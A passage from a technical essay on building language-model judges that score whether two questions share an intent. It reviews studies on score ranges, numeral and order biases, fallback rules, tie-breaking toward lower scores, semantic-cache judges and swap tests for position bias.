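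The range also mattered less when the task was well defined. For sentence similarity, the ICC between a model's scores on the three ranges was 0.955 for Llama 3.3 and 0.922 for DeepSeek V3.2. For chatbot answers, where raters had to weigh helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity, the average across models was 0.740. Defining intent clearly may therefore improve a question judge more than changing the range.

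The study can't show whether five permitted scores work better than three or a hundred, because raters could use fractions on every range. They could give 3.7 out of 5 just as they could give 74 out of 100, so the study tests the range and not the number of points. The similarity prompt also includes vocabulary and sentence structure in what it counts as similarity. The people and the models had the same instructions, so the agreement between them is partly about wording.

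### Coarser and finer scales

In a second set of tests, Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the number of points. Their ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, using whole numbers from 1 to 7, from −3 to 3 and from 0 to 100, and decimals from 0 to 1. Combining each model and scale with three levels of prompt detail gave 120 designs for each task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. The average error was 0.44 points on the 0–100 and decimal scales and 0.55 on the two seven-point scales.

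Rounding may explain much of this gap. An average of ten people's ratings can be 4.3, but a judge limited to whole numbers must answer 4 or 5. If errors on the finer scales follow a bell curve and rounding adds an independent error, rounding would raise the average error from about 0.33 to 0.40 for sentiment and from about 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity. The actual errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61.

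This also helps to reconcile the two studies, which seem to disagree about toxicity. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, agreement on toxicity was highest on the 0–5 range, with an ICC of 0.862 against 0.834 for 0–100, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the lowest error on 0–100. A 1–7 scale of whole numbers requires rounding, while a 0–5 range with fractions does not. Both results make sense if the range matters little and rounding does some harm when the target is an average.

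For question intent, rounding matters when the target is an average of human scores. If ten people score each pair, the target can be 0.43, which a judge limited to five scores can't give. If the aim is to decide which of five descriptions fits a pair, a finer scale adds no useful information. A project that needs finer scores can keep the five anchors and average the scores of several judges. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, averaging three designs with different models cut the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

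In their study, changing only the scale moved a judge's average score by up to 0.93 points after conversion to a 1 to 7 scale. The −3 to 3 scale, which was unsuitable for toxicity, was largely responsible, and without it the largest shift was 0.29. A harmless remark should get −3 on that scale, but 0 looks like the natural score for something neutral, and 0 converts to a 4 out of 7. A judge comparing questions on a scale from −1 to 1 could have the same problem, because 0 might mean either "unrelated" or "halfway to a match".

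Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most. With all scales included, changing only the scale moved the bias more, by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.11 for the model and 0.10 for the prompt, but the −3 to 3 scale accounts for this difference too. Once they excluded it, changing the scale moved the toxicity bias by 0.07 points and changing the model moved it by 0.15. The model also largely determined whether scores were too high or too low.

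No model was best on every scale, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. A designer should therefore test the model and the scale together.

### Preferred numbers, labels and order

A judge's scores can depend on which numerals stand for the points. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models score 1,600 news summaries on four versions of a five-point scale: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. For the coherence of the summaries, Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with people's scores was 0.43 on 3–7 and 0.26 on 2–6, while Qwen2.5 14B's was 0.47 on 1–5 and 0.31 on 2–6.

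Part of the explanation is that models are biased towards particular numbers. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to answer 4 and two smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2. Fujinuma reduced this bias by subtracting a smaller model's bias from that of a larger model in the same family, using the probabilities each gave to the possible scores. This raised Qwen2.5 14B's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44. The method requires access to both models' probabilities. Fujinuma tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less biased.

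A judge's bias towards one number is most harmful if that number is next to the cut-off for a match. On a 1–5 scale where 4 counts as a match, a judge that gives 4 too often would produce too many matches. A designer can check for this bias by plotting how often the judge gives each score, then changing the numerals to see whether the peak stays with the same number or the same description.

The order and labels of the scores can matter as well. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five models to score answers to instructions from 1 to 5. The original prompt described the scores from lowest to highest. They then reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a model answer labelled as worth 5. On a benchmark of 2,780 answers, this is how often the score changed for the strongest and weakest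 of the models in the table of results they discuss most:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score described first | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions shuffled | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Model answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of each change, because scores can differ between runs of the same prompt, even with the setting Li and colleagues used to make replies as repeatable as possible. They give no rate for running the original prompt twice. Reversing the descriptions moved GPT-4o's scores by only 0.29 points on average, including the answers whose scores stayed the same.

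The different scores weren't necessarily worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people's scores was 0.567 with the original prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the first four changes. Li and colleagues recommend trying a descending order or unusual labels, but the benefit depended on the model. Letters slightly improved DeepSeek-V3's correlation with people on this benchmark but lowered Qwen3-8B's. Letters have another drawback for scoring question intent. They resemble school grades, so a low one could imply poor work when it should only mean that the two questions have different intents.

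The model answers had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues gave a model answer a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give scores close to that one to the answers they were judging. Prompts for comparing questions seldom contain a model answer, but they often contain worked examples with scores. The study began when adding a single 4-point example to the prompt of a judge for a financial adviser shifted the scores of unrelated answers. That is a reason to spread worked examples across the scale and to check whether removing one changes the scores the model gives.

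### Picking the odd one out

People often find it easier to compare things than to score them. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025), in *IDEAlign*, showed teachers three pieces of writing at a time and asked which differed most from the other two in its ideas. The pieces were notes on students' mathematical reasoning or feedback on students' essays. To turn the choices into a score for a pair, they count how often the third piece was the odd one out:

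sim(A, B) = triplets where neither A nor B is the odd one out / all triplets containing A and B

If A and B appear together in 12 triplets and the teachers pick the third piece in 9 of them, the score is 0.75.

Nam and colleagues then gave four models the same task, and also asked them for yes-or-no verdicts and for scores from 0 to 1. For the notes on reasoning, GPT-4.1's rank correlation with the teachers was 0.51 with yes-or-no verdicts, 0.56 with scores and 0.68 with triplets. Triplets did best in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, and scores did best in the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the reasoning notes. Scores did better than yes-or-no verdicts in all eight, even though Nam and colleagues averaged ten replies for each method, which gives yes-or-no verdicts some gradation too.

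This comparison favoured the triplets because the teachers had also judged triplets, and a model might agree with them more closely just because it did the same task. A fairer test would also compare the models with people who had scored each pair directly.

The larger problem for question matching is that one question must always be the odd one out. If "What is GDP?" and "What is the significance of GDP?" appear with a question about renewing a passport, the passport question is the obvious choice, and the GDP questions look like a perfect match although their intents differ. If "How do economists define GDP?" replaces the passport question, the question about significance becomes the odd one out. The score for a pair depends on the other questions in the set, so it can't support a claim that two questions have the same intent.

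Triplets are more useful for ranking the pairs in a fixed set of questions from most to least alike, but they take many judgements. Ten questions make 45 pairs and 120 triplets. The judge doesn't have to see every triplet, but each pair must appear often enough to get a stable score. Nam and colleagues estimated that they needed about 300 triplet judgements from teachers for a stable ranking of the essay feedback, and at least 600 for the reasoning notes.

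### Replies that don't fit the scale

With any scale, the judge may reply with no score or with one that the prompt doesn't allow. The software that reads the replies then needs a fallback rule, which can affect the results as much as the judge does.

Hasan and Lwowski studied rules for scoring replies that don't follow the required format, using multiple-choice tests for models that answer questions about images. In one test, a model had to say whether an industrial part was defective and replied, "The object is a nail." The test's software picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, so it recorded a "Yes", which happened to be correct. On the full set of 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% when unreadable replies were counted as wrong. The two rules gave identical results for the three models that answered in the required format.

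Neither rule scored the unreadable replies accurately. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of them without seeing the correct answers. The readers found a clear choice of option in only 23%, but the spelling rule marked 72% as correct. Counting them all as wrong was too strict, because 17% stated the correct answer in words.

Software can misread a reply even when it contains an answer. One reasoning model always gave an option letter, but its measured accuracy changed by 9.5 percentage points depending on which letter in its reply the software kept. Similarly, a model scoring two questions might write that 0.25 seems too low and 0.5 fits better, and software that keeps the first number would record 0.25.

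In Fujinuma's experiment, the fallback gave unreadable replies the lowest score on the scale and numbers above the top of the scale the highest. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had a correlation with people's scores of exactly zero on two of the four scales, with no variation when Fujinuma resampled the data, as one would expect if every summary had the same score. The model may have repeated one number, or its replies may all have been unreadable, and readers need to know how often the fallback applied to tell which.

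Giving unreadable replies the lowest score records a technical failure as a difference in intent. Leaving them out can also distort the results if the judge fails more often on long or difficult pairs. Suppose 50 replies out of 1,000 are unreadable and the other 950 average 0.40. The overall average would be 0.38 if the missing scores were all 0 and 0.43 if they were all 1. Reporting both shows how much the failures could change the average.

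Scores between the anchors need a rule too. If a judge with five permitted scores returns 0.65, rounding to the nearest gives 0.75 and rounding down gives 0.5, and these may fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for a match. It is better to run the judge again and record a failure if the score is still invalid. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting both the share of replies that break the format and the results under at least two rules for handling them. A paper on question matching should also state the number of retries allowed.

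Some systems can restrict a model's output to a list of permitted values, which rules out a score such as 0.65. The list should include an option for "no score".

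## Choosing the lower score when the judge is torn

In their prompt, Ambati and colleagues instruct a judge torn between two adjacent scores to give the lower one, so a pair that could be 0.5 or 0.75 gets 0.5. Two judges torn between the same scores will then choose the same one, which should make their scores more consistent. But the rule also pushes every doubtful score down, and whether that helps depends on what the scores are for.

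### When the lower score is the better choice

Let p be the probability that the higher anchor is correct. If the judge gives the higher score, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost of c_over. If it gives the lower score, it is wrong with probability p, at a cost of c_under. The lower score has the smaller expected cost when p × c_under is less than (1 − p) × c_over, which rearranges to:

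p < c_over / (c_over + c_under)

If scoring too high and scoring too low are equally harmful, the cut-off is 0.5. The judge should then pick the more likely anchor, and at even odds either will do. So the lower-score rule only makes sense if scoring too high does more harm.

In a service that reuses stored answers, a false match does more harm than a missed match. Suppose it does nine times as much. The judge should then give the higher score only when it is at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, sure. A judge that is 80% sure isn't torn, so the lower-score rule doesn't apply and it gives the higher score. If a missed match counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 for the lower score. The rule is too weak here because it covers only even odds, and the judge should also give the lower score when it is between 50% and 90% sure.

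The lower-score rule is wrong for some other uses. A team searching a model's training data for leaked test questions loses little by discarding a harmless question, but if it misses a leaked one, the model's test results may overstate its ability. If missing a leaked question is nine times as bad as discarding a harmless one, the team should discard any question with more than a 0.1 probability of being leaked, and a torn judge should give the higher score.

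In an invented example of both cases, a judge scores 1,000 pairs. It is confident that 200 of them match, and 180 of those are real matches. It is torn on another 100, of which 50 are real matches. None of the other 700 match.

| | Torn pairs get the lower score | Torn pairs get the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 20 | 70 |
| Missed matches | 50 | 0 |
| Precision | 90% | 77% |
| Recall | 78% | 100% |
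| Total cost, false matches 9 and missed matches 1 | 230 | 630 |
| Total cost, false matches 1 and missed matches 9 | 470 | 70 |

The example assumes that every torn pair is at the boundary between a match and a non-match, but on a five-score scale many won't be. If a service reuses an answer only when the score is 1, its users aren't affected by whether a pair scores 0.25 or 0.5. The rule still gives a pair torn between those scores 0.25, and the only effect is to lose the information that the judge was unsure.

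### What the rule does to averages

Many studies report average scores instead of acting on each pair, and the rule lowers those averages. If the judge is torn on a share t of pairs, adjacent scores are s apart, and the higher score is correct for a share p of the torn pairs, the average is too low by t × s × p. With 30% of pairs torn, a step of 0.25 and even odds that the higher score is correct, the shortfall is 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0375. Deciding each torn pair with a fair coin would remove this shortfall, because the coin would give the higher score as often as it is correct.

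A shortfall of 0.0375 is small, and if it were the same everywhere it would cancel out of any comparison. The trouble comes when the judge is torn more often on one group of questions than on another. Suppose it is torn on 10% of pairs in group A and 50% in group B, and that both groups would average 0.50 if a coin decided:

| Rule for torn pairs | Group A average | Group B average | Difference (A − B) |
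|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 0.4875 | 0.4375 | +0.05 |
| Fair coin | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| Higher score | 0.5125 | 0.5625 | −0.05 |

The lower-score rule creates a gap of 0.05 where no real difference exists, and the opposite rule creates the same gap in the other direction. Collecting more pairs shrinks the random error around each average but not the gap, so in a large study the gap would look statistically significant.

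Groups of questions probably do differ in this way. A long or vague question can fit two anchors, while a request for a single number usually fits one. Researchers who compare vague questions with precise ones, or one model's questions with another's, could mistake a difference in clarity for a difference in intent.

The rule makes any single resemblance harder to establish in Ambati and colleagues' study, but it could bias their estimate of the trained student's lead in either direction, because that estimate depends on how the scores compare with one another. If the judge was torn more often when comparing two opening questions, the rule would have lowered those scores most and made the lead look longer. If the judge was torn more often on the later questions, the lead would look shorter. The judge's reply has no field for doubt, so we can't tell from the scores which happened.

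The rose problem is a small example of this loss. The trained student's opening question was arguably closer to the untrained student's first question than to the second, but under the rule both pairs get 0.25.

### Two systems that refuse when in doubt

Services that reuse stored answers have the strongest reason to be strict. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, a design from Apple. Krites keeps one store of vetted answers and another of answers the service has generated while responding to users. If a new question's embedding is close enough to that of a question with a vetted answer, the user gets that answer immediately. If it falls just short, the user gets an answer in the usual way, and a judge model checks in the background whether the vetted answer would have been suitable. If the judge approves,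 Krites stores the vetted answer under the new question for the next person who asks it.

The judge can output only APPROVE or REJECT, so there is no scale on which to choose a lower score. Its strictness comes from the criteria, which require the two questions to have the same intent and matching names, places, times and quantities. They also cover whether the answer might be out of date or need personalising. A wrong approval is much worse than a wrong rejection, because later users get an answer to a different question until the entry drops out of the store. After a wrong rejection, they still get an ordinary answer, though not a vetted one.

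Singh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge on 100 pairs that had fallen short of the threshold. It agreed with people's accept or reject labels on 99. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%, so the judge could be wrong on about one pair in twenty. Singh and colleagues don't report how many pairs people accepted. If people accepted only a few, a judge that rejected every pair would have scored nearly as well.

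Their main results replace this judge with a hypothetical perfect one, which approves a pair exactly when the benchmark puts both questions in the same group. Under that assumption, the share of requests that received a vetted answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot conversations and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. The groups for the web searches came partly from another judge, the small model GPT-4.1-nano, so some of the labels that the perfect judge is assumed to match may be wrong.

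Singh and colleagues also estimate how many errors an imperfect judge would add. They put the upper limit at ε × p_prom, where ε is the judge's rate of false approvals on the pairs it judges and p_prom is the share of requests answered from approved entries. That limit is too low when real matches are rare. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 pairs, of which 50 match, and it approves all 50 along with 10 that don't. Its rate of false approvals is 1%, but 10 of the 60 approved entries, or 17%, are wrong.

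In the chatbot simulation, approved entries answered 11.2% of requests. If users asked for the wrong entries as often as the right ones, these invented figures would mean wrong answers to about 1.9% of requests, while the formula gives 0.1%. The system's thresholds already allowed an error rate of roughly 1% to 2%, so the judge could double it. Real matches may well be rare, because the simulation sent the judge the nearest stored question however distant it was. The share of approvals that are wrong has to be small, and it can be large even when a judge agrees with people on 99% of pairs.

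Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, handle doubtful cases in the software rather than in the prompt. Their system, SafeCache, works out the conditions that a stored answer depends on, such as whether the user has permission or whether the information is current, and checks them against the new request. In clear cases, it reuses the stored answer or generates a new one immediately. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the main tests, is called only for borderline cases and must reply VALID, INVALID or UNCERTAIN. SafeCache reuses the stored answer only if the reply is exactly VALID. It generates a new answer if the reply is UNCERTAIN or malformed, the call fails or the budget for calls has run out.

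This has an advantage over the lower-score rule. The model only has to report its doubt, and the software then does the same thing every time. Pan and colleagues' results also make it possible to compare three policies for the 1,911 borderline cases in their most cautious setting:

| Policy for borderline cases | Good answers reused | Bad answers reused |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse every answer | 1,861 | 50 |
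| Ask the judge | 1,818 | 9 |
| Reuse none | 0 | 0 |

In these cases, the judge cut the number of bad answers from 50 to 9 but also rejected 43 good ones. Its verdicts were correct 97.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a judge that always replied VALID. The real judge is still worth using if reusing a bad answer is even slightly worse than failing to reuse a good one.

Refusing every borderline case is much harder to justify. Compared with asking the judge, it avoids 9 bad answers but gives up 1,818 good ones, so it makes sense only if a bad answer is more than about 200 times as harmful as a missed reuse, which may be true of medical advice. SafeCache's automatic checks couldn't clear these cases, yet 97% of the stored answers were valid. Anyone who plans to refuse all borderline cases because they seem as likely to be wrong as right should first check how many of the stored answers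 are valid.

These counts come from 20 overlapping test splits, so some cases appear more than once and the 9 bad answers may include repeats. They also measure whether an answer was still valid, which can change even when the question stays the same, for instance when a user repeats a request after losing permission to see the result. Because Pan and colleagues count UNCERTAIN together with INVALID, we can't tell from their figures how often the judge used the third option or whether it improved the decisions.

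### Whether the instruction changes the scores

All of this assumes that a model follows the lower-score rule. To test that, one could give the same judge the same pairs with three versions of a prompt: one with no rule for doubtful cases, one that says to choose the lower score and one that says to choose the higher. Each version would need several runs, because scores can change between runs even when the prompt doesn't. If the rule works as intended, clear pairs will keep their scores and doubtful ones will move by one anchor. If clear pairs drop too, the model is treating the rule as a general request to be strict.

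The lower-score rule might also have no effect on the scores. Ambati and colleagues' judge gives its score before its justification, so unless it reasons before replying, it may have no step in which to compare two scores and find that both fit.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a hint about the lower-score rule, though it covers a different task and isn't a controlled test. It studied which values AI agents favour when two conflict in a task. A judge model scored records of the agents' behaviour, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion on a list. To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 of the records. Their instructions were to "assign the lower defensible score under ambiguity", but the judge's published prompt contains no such rule.

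The judge and the psychologists gave the same score for 91.8% of 1,080 criteria. When they disagreed, the psychologists most often gave a 1 and the judge a 2. The lower-score rule could have caused this by lowering the psychologists' scores. Dong and colleagues' explanation, that the judge gave too much credit for criteria an agent had only partly met, fits equally well. The instructions also differed in that the psychologists' general description of a 1 included ambiguous evidence and the judge's did not. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give both the same instructions. Likewise, in a study of question pairs, if only the people or only the judge has the lower-score rule, the agreement between them partly reflects the difference in instructions.

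There is better evidence that a prompt can make a judge stricter in general. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and used a judge model to check each plan against a list of requirements. They found that judge models small enough for them to run themselves were often too lenient. Telling the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, though they don't say by how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that longer prompts reduced leniency. A tie-breaking rule may have less effect, because it adds nothing unless the model recognises a tie, whereas listing weaknesses produces text that the marks can then depend on.

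A model judge may already be stricter than human experts. Goel and colleagues also had machine learning experts mark plans for 100 research goals, and compared their marks with those from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts thought a plan had failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time, depending on the model and the set of plans, when most thought it had met one. By a rough calculation, a majority of the three models passed about 30% of the requirements for the trained model's plans, while the experts passed about 80%.

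The models could pass a requirement only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven guidelines, which covered matters such as cost and clarity. The experts were generally willing to pass a requirement that the plan had addressed imperfectly. The right standard depends on what the marks are for, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But if the aim is to predict the experts' marks, a rule that lowers doubtful marks would increase an already large error.

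The same thing could happen with question pairs. Suppose a judge is already so strict that it is torn only when people would readily give the higher score. The higher score might then be correct for 80% of torn pairs. With 30% of pairs torn and a step of 0.25, the rule would lower the average by 0.06 instead of 0.0375, in addition to any reduction from the judge's strictness.

A lower-score rule is most likely to make scores too low in the middle of the scale, where a judge is probably torn most often. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks on the web, compares a judge's marks out of 10 with people's for 50 answers. They agreed closely on good and bad answers, but the judge was harsher on middling ones. This difference is not apparent from the overall correlation, which was 0.92. The rule would therefore have its largest effect where this judge's scores were already too low. Before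 adding the rule, a designer should compare the judge's scores with people's at each level of the scale.

### Other ways to handle doubt

A prompt can give the judge an "unsure" option. This keeps doubtful pairs out of the scores, but someone still has to decide what to do with them, and that decision affects the results. In another part of their study, Dong and colleagues asked six psychologists to identify the value that each of 240 records was meant to illustrate, with the option of answering "unable to determine". Of their 1,440 answers, 1,350 were correct, 45 were wrong and 45 were "unable to determine". Their accuracy was 93.8% if the unsure answers count as failures and 96.8% if they are left out.

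Studies handle unclear results differently. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI agents, has people check a judge and counts the cases they find ambiguous as agreement with the judge. That can make the judge look more accurate than it is, so the kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for one set of agents are hard to interpret without knowing how many cases were ambiguous. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, drops a check from an agent's score when the software can't parse the judge's reply, whereas SafeCache treats an unreadable reply as a refusal. Treating it as a refusal makes sense for a service that has to act on every request, but not for a study that reports averages.

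An unsure option also lets hard pairs go unscored, and these are often the ones a study most needs to score. The study should therefore report the share of unsure replies for each group of questions alongside its results. If the share is 5% for one group and 30% for another, the remaining pairs in the second group are probably skewed more toward easy ones.

Another approach is to run the judge several times and average the scores. *MCP-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents use software tools, does this with five versions of the judge's prompt, each listing the scoring criteria in a different order. If a question judge gave 0.5 twice and 0.75 three times, the average would be 0.65, which reflects the judge's doubt without pushing the score in a chosen direction. But the prompts must leave out the lower-score rule, because otherwise all five scores may be too low.

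Averaging repeated scores can reveal doubt only if the scores vary. When Dong and colleagues ran their judge five times on the same records with the same prompt, the scores for individual criteria agreed exactly in 94.8% of cases. A judge could be torn between two anchors and still give the same score every time. Changing the order of the anchors or the questions makes the scores more likely to reveal doubt, but it also introduces any order biases the model has.

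Two judges with opposite tendencies can also balance each other. *SLS-Bench* (2026) compares AI-written summaries of computer failures with reference summaries, using five labels from "mismatch" to "strong match". Its first judge was strict, so the researchers added Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was more forgiving of harmless additions. But Sonnet chose the right label for only 62% of the calibration examples and was more likely to overlook real violations. Averaging a strict judge with a lenient one removes bias only if their errors are about the same size, and checking this requires human scores. The difference between the judges hardly affected how systems ranked, since their rankings of 14 models had a correlation of 0.98.

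If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can apply the cut-off formula directly. Suppose a judge gives 0.75 a probability of 0.8 and 0.5 a probability of 0.2. If scoring too high is nine times as bad as scoring too low, the software would record 0.5, because 0.8 is below the cut-off of 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it would record 0.75. This method accounts for doubts that the lower-score rule misses, but it depends on the probabilities being accurate. Among pairs where the model gives the higher score a probability of 0.8, that score should be correct about 80% of the time. A designer can check this only by comparing a sample of the model's scores with people's scores.

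The simplest change to a written prompt is to ask the judge for a lower and a higher score, which differ only when two scores seem to fit. A service can then use the lower score, and a search for leaked test questions can use the higher one, without running the judge again. A researcher can report the average under each rule. In the example of groups A and B, the two averages would have shown that the gap depended on the rule.

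Only one line of the untested prompt for general questions given earlier would need to change. The instruction to give the lower score would become "If two adjacent scores both fit, report both, and state what would decide between them." Stating what would decide should help a person see whether the doubt comes from the questions or from the anchors. For the pair about blood alcohol, for example, the output might state that the score depends on whether the missing information counts as minor or substantial, which is a fault in the anchors that the designer can fix. A model might still report two scores for nearly every pair, or for none, so the designer should test the new line on both obvious and doubtful pairs before relying on it.

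## Testing whether the score depends on order, repetition or the choice of judge

A pair of questions might score 0.75 at first, then 0.5 after a developer swaps their order, reruns the prompt or uses another model as the judge. The developer can check for all of these changes without human scores, because the questions themselves haven't changed.

### Rating two questions is not like choosing an answer

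Aksoy and colleagues note that research on position bias still focuses almost entirely on judges that pick the better of two answers. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a judge can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and they proposed swapping the answers to correct for this (recounted in Ayyagari, *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026).

A judge of question intent gives the pair a single score, so it can't favour one question over the other. Swapping the questions changes the score only if the judge treats the first and second positions differently and the questions differ in a way that affects its scoring. For example, one of the two airport questions asks about trains and the other asks about every way of getting there. A judge might mistakenly check only whether an answer to the first question would satisfy the person asking the second. If the train question comes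 first, the answer covers only one of several ways to get there, so the judge gives 0.5. If the general question comes first, the answer includes the trains, so the judge gives 1.

A swap test can show that a score depends on the order of the two questions. The developer scores each pair twice, in separate calls, with the questions in opposite orders. If intent is defined symmetrically, the correct score is the same in both orders, so if the scores differ, at least one is wrong. *Striking a Balance* (2022) calls such tasks symmetric and says the model's confidence should also stay about the same. Passing the test doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a judge that gives every pair 0.5 also passes.

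Question entailment is an exception because it runs one way, so the correct verdict can change when the questions swap roles. A developer can still test whether the order in the prompt matters by labelling each question with its role, then putting the stored question first in one version and the new question first in the other. The verdict should be the same for both versions.

### People's ratings can depend on direction

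People don't always treat similarity as symmetric. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1977 that we say the portrait resembles the person, not that the person resembles the portrait, an example that *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) repeats. His contrast model treats similarity as a matter of matching features:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

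A and B are the sets of features of the two things, and f measures how much a set of features counts. The first term raises the similarity for features they share, and the other two lower it for features that only one thing has. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) traces the asymmetry to the weights, since the same set of features gets a different weight depending on which thing is the point of comparison.

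Suppose, with invented numbers, that North Korea and China share 4 features, North Korea has 2 of its own and China has 10. Let θ be 1, α be 0.3 and β be 0.1, so the unshared features of the country named first count for more. North Korea's similarity to China is then 4 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 2.4, while China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 3.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Tversky and Gati tested whether order affects similarity ratings by asking two groups of people to rate 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. The two groups saw the countries in each pair in opposite orders. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, with three prompt wordings and four levels of randomness, for a total of 96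 combinations.

The study looked for two signs of human-like behaviour. Scores should be significantly higher with the less prominent country first, and the difference should disappear when both orders appear in one prompt, where a person would notice the repetition. The study reports that nine of the 96 combinations met both conditions, though its table lists eight. About five would meet the first condition by chance if order had no effect, so this is weak evidence that the models share the human tendency. The models are also old by now.

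In one combination, GPT-4 showed an order effect when the two orders were in separate prompts but gave identical scores when both were in the same prompt. A swap test that puts both orders in one prompt can therefore miss an order effect.

People may also rate a question pair differently when its order is reversed. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), 1,102 participants rated how similar the relationship in one pair of words was to the relationship in another, and reversing the order changed some of the ratings. The researchers had expected this where a word pair has several relationships and shares only a less obvious one with the other pair. A question with several readings could have the same effect. Researchers who collect human scores should therefore vary the order too. A judge that fails a swap test is still wrong, because the definition of same intent is symmetric.

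### Swap tests on language models

The most direct evidence on question pairs comes from older language models. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to label pairs of Quora questions as duplicates or not. Reversing the order of the questions changed BERT's label on 3.7% of pairs, and changed the label from RoBERTa, a related model, on about 4.7%. Training BERT on both orders roughly halved its rate.

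Chen and colleagues also paired each question with itself, another check that needs no human scores. BERT labelled 2.4% of these identical pairs as different. A simple model based on word counts never changed its label in either test, but it was right on only 65% of Quora's pairs, compared with 90% for BERT.

BERT and RoBERTa learned from labelled pairs, whereas a judge model follows written instructions. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested more recent language models on whether mathematical statements contradict each other, which is also a symmetric relation. Of the 495 pairs the models judged contradictory, 49 got a different judgment when the statements were swapped. The paper gives the total as 5 times 93, which is 465, but the rate is about 10% either way. People had been less consistent on an earlier set of sentences.

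There seems to be no published swap test of an instructed judge model that rates question intent. The rates above, from 4% to 10%, are a reason to run one, but its result can't be predicted from them. A judge with five scores to choose from can change its answer in more ways than a yes-or-no classifier can, and current models may be more consistent than those in the studies.

A swap test also can't show whether the score depends on where in the questions the difference falls. Aksoy and colleagues moved one altered sentence around inside a document and found that GPT-4o and Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, penalised alterations in the first half more heavily, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points out of 100. The other five judges showed little or no such effect. The effect may not carry over to single questions, which are much shorter. If it did, a judge might score "Why should I upgrade?"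 and "When should I upgrade?" as further apart than two questions that differ in their last word, in both orders.

### When order looks like a difference between methods

An order effect distorts a comparison most when one method's questions always appear in the same position. Suppose two equally good systems predict a user's next question, and a judge compares each prediction with the question the user then asked. The predictions are usually broader than the real questions, and the judge scores a pair 0.04 higher when the broader question comes first. If system X's predictions always come first and system Y's always come second, X will average 0.04 more than Y, however many pairs the judge scores.

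Running both orders for both systems is safer than always putting the prediction first, which would help only if both systems' predictions were equally broad. If running both requires too many model calls, the software can choose the order at random for each pair, which turns the order bias into random noise.

Ambati and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained students could have this problem if the trained student's question always came first. In the rose problem, that student opened with a broad question about the whole plan. A judge that checks only whether the first question covers the second would match a broad opening question to many later, narrower ones, so the trained student would appear to be ahead. Reversing the order could remove some of that lead, and separate heatmaps for the two orders would show whether it does.

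Swapping the order for only some models creates a similar problem. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how judges choose between an answer in English and one in another language. They averaged the results from both orders for every model except GPT-5.1, which they ran in one order because of their budget. Any gap between GPT-5.1 and the other models in that test may partly reflect the order of the answers.

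### What averaging both orders removes and hides

A common remedy is to average the scores from the two orders. RAGAS, a software library for evaluating question-answering systems, does this in its answer-accuracy metric, as Han, Titericz and colleagues describe in *Judge's Verdict* (2025). Two prompts show a judge the user's question, the system's answer and a reference answer, in different orders. Each returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial alignment or 4 for exact alignment. The metric divides both scores by 4 and averages them:

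score = ½ (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

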